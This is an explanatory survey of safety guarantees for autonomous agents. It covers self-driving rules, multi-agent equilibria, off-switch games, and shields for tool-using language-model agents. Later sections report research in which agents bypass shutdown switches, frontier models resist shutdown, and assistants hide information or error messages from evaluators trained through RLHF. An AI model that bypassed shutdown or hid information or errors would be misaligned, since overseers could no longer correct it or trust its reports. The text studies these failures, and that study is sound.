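Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the run has a fixed chance of ending after each step. With γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average. Raising γ to 0.9999 extends the average to 10,000 steps but makes the problem harder to solve. In the earlier example of an agent with limited memory, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.9999 increases the memory needed for the same error bound from 11 steps to 31.

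If a guarantee is based on the worst moment of a run, a late failure still counts as a failure. Jahanshahi and Chen multiply the safety margin at each moment by a positive, time-dependent weight and take the smallest result. A positive weight can't make a negative margin positive, so the result is negative if the margin is negative at any moment.

### Errors between observations

Partial observation adds another way for risk to grow over time. Between readings, a robot has to predict its own movement, and the error in its estimate can increase. Jahanshahi and Chen bound this increase with Grönwall's inequality. If the error was at most r at the last reading, then after τ seconds it is at most

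r e^(Lτ) + (w/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

Here w is the rate at which disturbances add new error, and L measures how fast an existing error can grow on its own. For example, a small error in the estimated angle of a balancing pole grows as the pole tips over. If L is zero, the bound is r + wτ.

Suppose r is 0.5 metres and w is 0.1 metres per second.

| Time since last reading | Error bound if L = 0 | Error bound if L = 0.5 per second |
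|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.6 m | 0.95 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.0 m | 8.3 m |
| 10 seconds | 1.5 m | 104 m |

A new reading can bring the error back down. In Jahanshahi and Chen's analysis, the error bound returns to the calibrated radius r at every sampling time. If every reading does this, the required safety margin depends on the longest gap between readings, not the length of the run. But a reading can correct an error only if it contains information about that error. A stationary robot that measures only its distance from an antenna can't correct an error in its estimated direction from the antenna.

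The radius is only a statistical limit, so the engineer also has to prevent its risk from adding up over the run. Jahanshahi and Chen do this by calibrating on the largest error in each complete run. Their five-second runs have 251 sampling times, and a single 5% risk covers them all. If they calibrated each sampling time separately and used the union bound to keep the total risk at 5%, each time could have a risk of only 0.02%. That would require at least 5,019 calibration runs, compared with 19 when calibrating on complete runs.

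In Vahs and colleagues' method, the risk adds up with each interval between measurements. With 8,000 particles, the lowest risk they can certify per interval is about 1 in 8,000. At five measurements a second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls below 95% after 82 seconds. A 95% guarantee for a full hour would take about 350,000 particles.

More frequent measurements can even weaken this guarantee. Doubling the measurement rate doubles the number of intervals, and the formula assigns each one the same risk even though it is half as long. The extra information may make the robot safer, but the bound doesn't reflect that.

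### When a longer run adds no risk

Some probabilistic guarantees hold for unlimited time. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) describes one that uses a risk score V, which is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting score V(x₀). Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100.

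No such score exists for a bounded region in which the noise never dies away. But a robot that finishes its task, parks and locks its wheels may no longer be exposed to noise, in which case waiting longer adds no risk. For other systems, Santoyo and colleagues let the score rise by up to β per second on average, which bounds the risk at V(x₀) + βT after T seconds. With V(x₀) = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, the bound is 2% after 100 seconds and 100% after 9,900 seconds.

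The total risk can also stay small if the risk per step falls quickly enough. Suppose a robot backing away from a cliff has a 1% chance of falling at the first step, and the risk halves at each later step. By the union bound, its total risk is at most 2%, however long it keeps going.

Uncertainty about something that doesn't change during the run counts only once. If there is a 1% chance that an engineer's list of possible transitions is incomplete, and the shield always works when the list is complete, the chance that the shield fails is at most 1% for a run of any length.

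## What if the other agents do not follow the same safety rules?

The separate action lists and contracts for teams work only if every agent obeys its shield. Suppose cart 1 reaches the junction and cart 2 belongs to another firm. Cart 1's designer can't give cart 2 a list of permitted actions, and may not know how cart 2 chooses its actions. Cart 2 is an uncontrolled agent, like a pedestrian, a human driver or an opponent in a game. The designer can still prove guarantees about cart 1, but they have to depend on an assumption about what cart 2 might do instead of a contract.

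### Assuming the worst

The most cautious assumption is that cart 2 may do anything physically possible. Safety then becomes a game in which cart 1 tries to avoid a crash and cart 2 tries to cause one. An engineer can solve this game with the usual elimination, treating cart 2's moves as part of the environment. At the junction, the resulting shield permits "Wait" but not "Go", because cart 2 might go too. If cart 2 parks at the junction, cart 1 waits forever.

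On a shared track, even waiting does not keep cart 1 safe, because cart 2 can drive into it. Cart 1 can retreat only until it reaches the end of the track. The elimination therefore removes every state in which cart 2 can reach cart 1, and the shield has no actions left to permit.

Ordinary traffic has the same problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car surrounded by other cars. Nothing the car does can stop one of them from hitting it. This situation can arise on any highway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked.

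A designer can make the worst-case approach workable by weakening the rule, so that a collision counts as a failure only if the agent's own vehicle was moving. A parked car always satisfies this weaker rule, which is called passive safety. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) calls it a weak guarantee, because other traffic may still hit the stopped car.

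Hidden information causes fewer problems with an opponent than within a team. A hard guarantee must cover every action the opponent could take, including lucky guesses, so it doesn't matter what the opponent sees or believes. The designer can treat the opponent's possible moves as extra transitions and track one belief support, as for a single agent. The problem therefore stays decidable, unlike the search for separate shields for teammates.

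The opponent's knowledge matters when the guarantee allows some risk. Suppose a courier picks one of two gates at random and an opponent blocks one of them. The courier gets through half the time if the opponent can't see the choice, but never gets through if the opponent can see it.

In 2021, Carr and colleagues studied safety in one-sided partially observable games, where one player sees the whole state and the other sees only part of it. Melcer and colleagues point out that their method relies on strong assumptions, including that one agent observes everything relevant to safety. Robots from two firms in a warehouse, each with its own cameras, wouldn't meet that condition.

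### Assuming limits on what others do

Human drivers assume that the car ahead may brake hard but won't suddenly reverse, so they don't plan for the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned this kind of assumption into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, which is a weaker promise than never being in one.

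The simplest rule is about following another car. The rear car must leave enough room to stop if the front car brakes suddenly, even if the rear car is accelerating when this happens and takes a moment to respond. The minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, and b is the braking it then guarantees. B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

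Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds, reaching 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car travels 25 metres while braking, so the gap must be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

When the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees enough room for this, so each dangerous period ends without a collision. The same argument applies to every such period, so it covers a drive of any length.

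If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The safe gap is then 45.4 metres, so the rear car is 5 metres too close. In the worst case it hits the front car at about 6.3 m/s, even though it followed every rule. The table shows how the required gap depends on the front car's assumed braking rate.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
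| 7 m/s² | 36.8 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| no limit | 65.4 m |

The last row treats the front car as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. The rear car also can't know the front car's true braking limit, so they want regulators to set the limit it should assume. A driver model in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) follows a United Nations regulation and assumes the other car brakes at no more than 7 m/s². A regulator can decide who is to blame if a car brakes harder than that, but can't ensure that no car will.

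RSS also avoids the conflict between rules that left a cart with no permitted action when it had a gate ahead and a follower behind. RSS makes the follower responsible for keeping a safe gap, so on a single lane every rule sets an upper limit on acceleration, and a car can obey them all by obeying the strictest. If a car also had to speed up when another approached from behind, that rule could conflict with the one requiring it to brake for the car ahead.

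Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions on a multi-lane road if all cars respond properly. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) analyses the rules in terms of assumptions and guarantees, which makes them resemble the contracts between cooperating agents. But here nobody has checked that the other drivers will follow the rules. When another driver breaks one, RSS requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. The car plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before.

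RSS's focus on blame can leave people unprotected. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car may hit them without breaking its guarantee.

### What theorem provers have checked

Rules like these are simple enough for computer-checked proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that cars following the rules don't collide in the direction of travel. The method also translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, and produces monitors that compare simulated cars with the model. A monitor could detect that a real car had braked harder than the model allows,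 but by then the gap might already be too short to avoid a collision.

Airliners have a similar problem, because they can't control the planes they might collide with. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues (2015) used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to work out the positions and speeds from which each instruction is safe. Their theorem rules out near collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It assumes that the pilot follows the instruction as modelled and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

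In some cases, these safe regions conflicted with the instructions that a development version of ACAS X actually gave, so the proof certified the regions but not the whole system. The proof also doesn't cover an aircraft that turns or changes its climb rate during the encounter.

### Road users hidden from view

A car may also have to avoid traffic it can't see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions that the robotaxi company Waymo reported in 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car and a delivery truck hid a cyclist. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle turning left. The collisions caused only minor injuries, and the reports don't assign blame.

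The standard remedy is to assume that every blind spot may contain a road user. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) gives each possible hidden obstacle a range of positions and speeds and calculates everywhere it could go. Its planner prevented all collisions in three simulated intersections. The ranges serve the same purpose as a belief support, and later observations can shrink them. For example, if the car has just observed an empty stretch of road, a vehicle can be there now only if it had time to drive in.

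Nyberg and colleagues add a planner that looks ahead to what the car will be able to see. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps only branches that avoid the predicted movements of visible traffic, assuming that nothing emerges from a blind spot. The car must also be able to brake safely from the end of each branch it keeps, whatever the visible and hidden vehicles do within their assumed limits. If no branch meets both conditions, the car carries out the braking plan it checked in the previous cycle, so it always has a safe plan in reserve.

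In the simulation, a car has a target speed of 15 m/s as it drives over the crest of a hill, where visibility drops from 50 metres to 15. It brakes at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 15 m/s it needs 25.5 metres to stop, so it has to slow to about 11 m/s in case there is a stationary car just out of sight.

The simulation compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden traffic and couldn't stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. The second added a safety filter, which prevented the crash but made an emergency stop whether or not anything was there. The third looked ahead and slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene.

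The guarantee assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden vehicles follow the traffic rules. The simulated vehicles also never drive backwards, so the proof for the crest doesn't cover a car coming the wrong way. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would allow for some errors in perception.

### Predicting others from data

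An engineer can measure how far other agents usually stray from a prediction instead of choosing a limit on their behaviour. Conformal prediction, used earlier to compute a radius for errors in a robot's own position, can also compute one for errors in a pedestrian's predicted path. If the radius is 1 metre, the car keeps an extra metre away from that path.

As before, future runs have to resemble the calibration runs. Suppose the car drove slowly and kept 2 metres away from pedestrians while the engineer collected the data. With the new 1-metre radius, it passes closer, and pedestrians who used to walk straight on now jump aside. The radius was correct for how pedestrians behaved under the old policy, but using it changes that behaviour. Measuring again gives a different radius, which changes the policy again.

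Simulation alone doesn't solve this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may accurately predict the accident rate of one driving policy and still be wrong about another. If the new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not model how they react.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) recalibrate repeatedly until the radius stops changing. In one simulation, three agents crossed each other's paths, and each used conformal regions to predict where the others would be. An agent's true position was meant to fall outside its predicted region at most 10% of the time.

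| Calibration | Outside the region | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with the predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two agents, only one of which used conformal regions, calibrating once had the opposite effect and made the regions far too large. The other agent fell outside its region only 0.3% of the time, against a limit of 15%, and the large regions sometimes led to a deadlock. Knowing that others will react is therefore not enough to fix the problem, because the reaction may make the radius either too small or too large.

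Binny and Dixit's guarantee holds only once the process has converged. They prove that it converges if each change in the radius leads to a smaller change in the next one. In the three-agent test, the version without retraining seemed to settle after four rounds but started changing again when they ran it longer. The process also begins with no safety margin, and agents driving that way collided in 43% of the two-agent runs, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

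Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead guarantee safety after every update. They start with a radius known to be safe and then shrink it in steps small enough to allow for people's reactions. Let r be the current radius, q the radius that the latest data support, and κ the most that others' deviations can grow for each metre by which the radius changes. The new radius r′ must satisfy

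r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In one test, a drone flew among five others with κ = 0.6 and a starting radius r of 8 metres. The first data supported a radius q of about 1.31 metres. Switching directly to q would have cut the radius by 6.69 metres, which could have increased the other drones' deviations by up to 4 metres. The formula gave a radius of 3.82 metres instead. After several more rounds, the radius settled at about 1 metre.

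In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, this method kept the pedestrian inside the predicted region in at least the required 90% of runs, with a final radius of about 0.78 metres. When the car used each new q directly, the pedestrian almost always left the region in the early rounds. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once, failed almost every time. In the drone test, even the methods without a correction had no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to the changes.

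The method needs a known limit on how strongly others react, and some reactions have no useful limit. Suppose a pedestrian crosses whenever the gap in traffic is at least three seconds. Shortening the gap from 3.01 to 2.99 seconds makes the pedestrian wait instead of cross, so a tiny change in the car's plan changes the pedestrian's position by several metres. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below 1/3. The drone test didn't meet this condition, but its radius settled anyway.

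The guarantee also applies to each update separately. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow a 5% chance that the data for an update are misleading. After 20 updates, the union bound on the chance that at least one used misleading data reaches 100%, so it provides no guarantee for the 20 updates together.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), by the same team, extends the method to barrier functions. With high confidence over the data, the system stays in its safe region for a fixed time with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee requires the controller to be able to satisfy the barrier condition, with the extra margin, in every state.

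The correction becomes harder when several agents recalibrate at once. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) simulated teams of three ground vehicles and three drones moving in formation around obstacles. Each type of robot had to stay within its error margin in at least 90% of missions. When the teams ignored the effects of their own updates, they fell below this target and more robots collided. When each robot corrected only for changes to its own margin, the drones fell below the target after the fifth update. A correction that accounted for changes to all the margins kept both types above 90%.

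That correction requires the robots to share their error scores with their neighbours. Two competing firms that each update their cars in private are more like the robots that corrected only for themselves. Each firm's update changes the traffic that the other firm has just measured. Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to any update. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the possible causes. A limit on how people react to one car's new policy doesn't cover these changes.

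### Agents with their own aims

If other agents pursue their own goals, a designer might predict their behaviour from their interests. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, unless the change breaks a shared constraint. Because the constraints are shared, the policies open to each agent depend on what the others do.

Suppose each cart at the junction earns 1 for going and 0 for waiting, and the constraint forbids both from going at the same time. "Cart 1 goes, cart 2 waits" is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Cart 2 would earn more by going, but the constraint doesn't allow it while cart 1 is going. "Both wait" isn't an equilibrium, because either cart could gain by going.

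The constraint is part of the definition, and nothing in it makes the other firm comply. If that firm never adopted the constraint, its cart, cart 2, can earn more by going, and the carts crash. A penalty for crashing would deter the firm only if it mattered more to the firm than the time saved.

The carts can crash even if both accept the constraint, because "cart 1 waits, cart 2 goes" is also an equilibrium. If cart 1 follows the first equilibrium and cart 2 follows the second, both go, which is unsafe even though each equilibrium is safe. The carts need a shared convention, such as priority for traffic from the right, to choose the same equilibrium.

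*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds a generalized Nash equilibrium under a constraint that must hold in every state. The algorithm first looks for states from which the team can stay safe forever. It then improves the agents' policies one at a time, allowing only actions that keep the team within those states. The agents all share one reward, so the result covers cooperating teams but not rival firms. It also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the outcome of every action is certain.

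An algorithm that changes one agent's policy at a time may leave even a cooperating team in a poor equilibrium. Suppose two robots carry a beam towards a pillar and both plan to pass on the left, which is blocked. Both could safely pass on the right, but if only one changes sides, the beam hits the pillar. The algorithm may therefore find no improvement and classify the collision as unavoidable. It may then exclude states from which the team could have stayed safe, although this doesn't make the safety guarantee false.

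Learning causes a more serious problem. Li and Azizan prove that the policies converge when one algorithm updates every agent in turn, and the earlier method for potential games also relied on agents taking turns. But another firm's cart may update its policy at any time, to increase a reward that cart 1's designer doesn't know. After the update, cart 1 may still be following its policy from an equilibrium that no longer exists.

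An engineer can still use an equilibrium to predict what cart 2 will probably do, much as Nyberg and colleagues' planner uses its forecast of visible traffic. But cart 1 also needs a braking plan that works if cart 2 does something else.

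## Will an agent still accept being switched off when it and its overseer know different things?

A braking plan protects a cart from other people's carts, but not from a mistake in its own goal. If the goal is wrong, a person has to be able to switch the cart off. An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would let a person switch it off.

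In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U. The robot also wants to maximise U, but has only a probability distribution over it. It has three options:

- act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0)

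Suppose the action is worth 4 with probability 75% and −6 with probability 25%.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth 4 | If it is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | −6 | 1.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The general proof is that a rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. That is at least as much as acting or switching off would yield, in every case and therefore on average. Deferring is strictly better on average whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

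The result depends on the person's decision being informative. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth 3(1 − e) − 1.5e, or 3 − 4.5e, so the robot defers only if e is below 1/3. Now suppose the robot has learned more and is 99% sure that the action is worth 4. Acting is worth 3.9 and deferring is worth 3.96 − 4.02e, so the robot defers only if she is wrong less than about 1.5% of the time.

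Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Such a robot would defer more but be less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A robot may also refuse to defer if it starts with wrong assumptions about the person's values or rationality, a problem raised by Carey and recounted in *The Veto Variable* (2026).

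*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an agent might not defer. First, the agent might not value learning. The proof assumes that free information never makes a decision worse, but this can be false for agents that don't maximise expected payoff. Second, the agent might value learning but doubt that deferring would reveal the person's actual preferences.

### When each side has private information

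The original proof also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The agent and the person each receive an observation of the state, and neither sees the other's. They still share a payoff, and the person is still rational.

In the paper's main example, an agent has code that would delete files on a person's computer. The agent can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code; not running it has a payoff of 0.

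| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always defers, the person has to decide knowing only the version. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she allows it only on 2.0. The overall average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only when the code is modern. The person's replies stay the same, and the only change is that legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where she would have blocked it in case it was modern. This raises the average payoff by 3/4, to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

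The agent bypasses the switch in half of all runs, and does so for the person's benefit. This is still a safety problem because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff might leave out something she cares about. An off switch is useful partly because it lets a person correct such omissions.

The agent can always defer to the person without lowering the payoff if its own observation adds nothing to what the person's observation reveals about the state. This holds even if the person doesn't see the whole state. If the person's observation instead adds nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to defer.

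The effect of full communication on deference depends on who shares information. If the agent can tell the person which code it has, it can always defer, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the person can tell the agent which version she has, the average payoff is also 2, but the agent no longer needs her approval. An engineer who wants to keep the switch in use should therefore make sure the agent can tell the person what it knows.

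These results cover a single decision and assume that asking carries no penalty and that both sides know the rules of the game. Even in this simple setting, finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard.

### When more information reduces deference

Giving the person only some of the missing information can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the file example, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

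| Person's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, she allows the code on 2.0 and blocks it on both versions that start with 1. The agent's best policy is then to always defer, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If the overseer sees the full version number, she can also allow code on version 1.1, where type B has a payoff of 3. But the same rule is wrong for type A, because she would allow it on 1.1, where its payoff is -2, and block it on 1.0, where its payoff is 1. The agent therefore runs type A without asking and defers to her only when the code is type B. The average payoff is 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always defers.

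Making the agent less informed can also make it defer less often. In another example, a bug-fixing assistant that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" bugs defers in the first two cases. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few.

Limited communication can also backfire. Suppose the agent sees X, Y or Z, the person sees a number from 1 to 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

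| Person sees | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent does best by always deferring, and the person allows the action only when she sees 4, for an average payoff of 2.5. If the agent can send one of two messages, it does best by telling the person whether it sees X or Y and acting without asking when it sees Z. The average payoff is then about 3.29, compared with 3.25 for the best policy that always defers. With three messages, the agent can report exactly what it sees, and always deferring is best again.

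This is a simplified version of an example by Garber and colleagues, with one payoff changed. In their version, the entry for 3 and Z corresponds to 1 instead of 1.5, and with two messages, always deferring ties for the best result. The change breaks the tie, so their theorem holds. They also prove that an agent can defer less when the person is able to tell it less.

### Making deference part of the goal

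Later proposals try to make an agent defer without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent doing a task with many steps chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight. Its reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned. The original off-switch game is a special case of this setup.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an existing goal so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and neither prevents nor causes the press. An extension covers any new agents that the agent creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game and proves that a small set of utility functions is enough to make the agent accept correction. These proofs apply only to an agent that has the specified goal, so an engineer still has to establish that training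 produced that goal.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that unfinished tasks led some frontier language models to resist shutdown. Their paper is cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way to turn any agent run into a shutdown test. The finding is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which covers only agents that maximise the person's payoff and treat her decision as evidence about it.

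### When an assistant hides information

A person can use an off switch well only if she knows what is happening, and an agent may influence what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever hide information from her. They model the person and the assistant as the two players in a Dec-POMDP. Both receive the reward R(s, a₁, a₂; θ), but only the person knows her preferences, θ.

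An action interferes with observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the person strictly more information. One signal is strictly more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, but not the reverse.

Suppose a person wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on Nvidia graphics cards. She sees a list of three versions, but only one works with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. If it leaves the list alone, she has a one in three chance of choosing correctly. If it removes the two incompatible versions, she always succeeds.

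Emmons and colleagues use a ten-version form of this example to prove that an assistant sometimes has to interfere to get the best result. It doesn't have to if it has no private information or can tell the person everything it observes. The result also depends on whether interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, under this definition, some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference. But a real user may not know the policy, and may conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

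An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, the person chooses between two computers that differ only in a minor feature. The assistant makes one look like a different type, because her choice will then reveal a preference that matters ten times as much for a later decision. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't remove this incentive, but letting both of them send messages does.

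Human error provides a third incentive. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option, which the person then expects to be worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. In their model, the person gets an average value of about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

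The paper also simulates a person choosing among five products, some of which the assistant could hide. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it was worth hiding. Both players followed fixed rules, so the results don't show how often a trained assistant would interfere.

### Feedback from people who see only part of a run

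Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of outputs or runs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when evaluators see only part of each run. It assumes that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and usually prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. If a given state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

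In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1, and may now try to install CUDA. Success is worth another 10, and failure is worth −5. The agent can hide error messages, which makes a failure worth −6 instead. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose she considers these equally likely, and an installation succeeds half the time.

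| Agent's policy | True average value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and that she overestimates it more. In this example, she prevents this only if she is more than 5/6 sure that there was a failure when the log is silent.

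But an evaluator's suspicion can also mislead training. If installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt the installation openly. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result to avoid being underestimated.

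Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The theorem assumes that observations contain no randomness.

Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so her feedback can reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward model that assigns an enormous value to success with errors hidden could fit all her choices and still teach the agent to hide errors. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for her beliefs found it in three, once by luck.

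*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach in theory. If a robot hand only appears to grasp a ball, the training method should treat the evaluator's approval as approval of a real grasp. The paper describes the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features such as "the ball was grasped", so an engineer doesn't have to model what she believes about the whole state.

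Emmons and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

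## What can be guaranteed for language-model agents that use software tools?

Engineers can limit what a language model can do even if they aren't sure what goal it learned in training. A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, send an email or change a database record. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the result goes into the model's context window, the text it can use to choose its next action. A program that inspects each call before it runs can therefore act as a shield.

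| Part of the formal model | For a language-model agent | What an engineer can specify exactly |
|---|---|---|
| State | files, accounts, permissions, other people's plans | database records, but not people's plans |
| Observation | tool outputs that are still in the context window | the text, but not how the model will interpret it |
| Action | a tool call with its arguments | the tool and simple arguments, but not everything a program or an email might cause |
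| Bad state | a lost file, a leaked secret | "no copy of the file exists", but not "the email is harmful" |
| Shield | a check before each call | the code of the check, but not always the facts it needs |

Software can enforce a rule such as "refunds go only to the card that paid" exactly, by comparing two fields in a database. A rule such as "don't reveal anything confidential" requires a judgement about meaning, which a list of permitted calls cannot replace.

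Even an exact rule can fail, because the agent sees the state only when it asks, and other people and agents keep changing it.

### A correct check and a lost file

Suppose agent 1 may delete a file only if a backup exists, and agent 2, which frees up storage, may delete a backup only if the original file exists.

| Step | Event | Original | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 looks for the backup and finds it | exists | exists |
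| 2 | Agent 2 looks for the original and finds it | exists | exists |
| 3 | Agent 2 removes the backup | exists | gone |
| 4 | Agent 1 deletes the original | gone | gone |

The file is lost even though both checks gave correct answers, because Agent 1 checked the state at step 1 but its rule is about the state at step 4. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

A shield that tracks the belief support would prevent the loss if its model included agent 2. After step 1, the support contains only the state in which both copies exist. One step later, it also contains the state with no backup, so the shield blocks the deletion. Checking again doesn't make the deletion permissible, because agent 2 could always act after the latest check. The guarantee still holds, but agent 1 can never delete anything.

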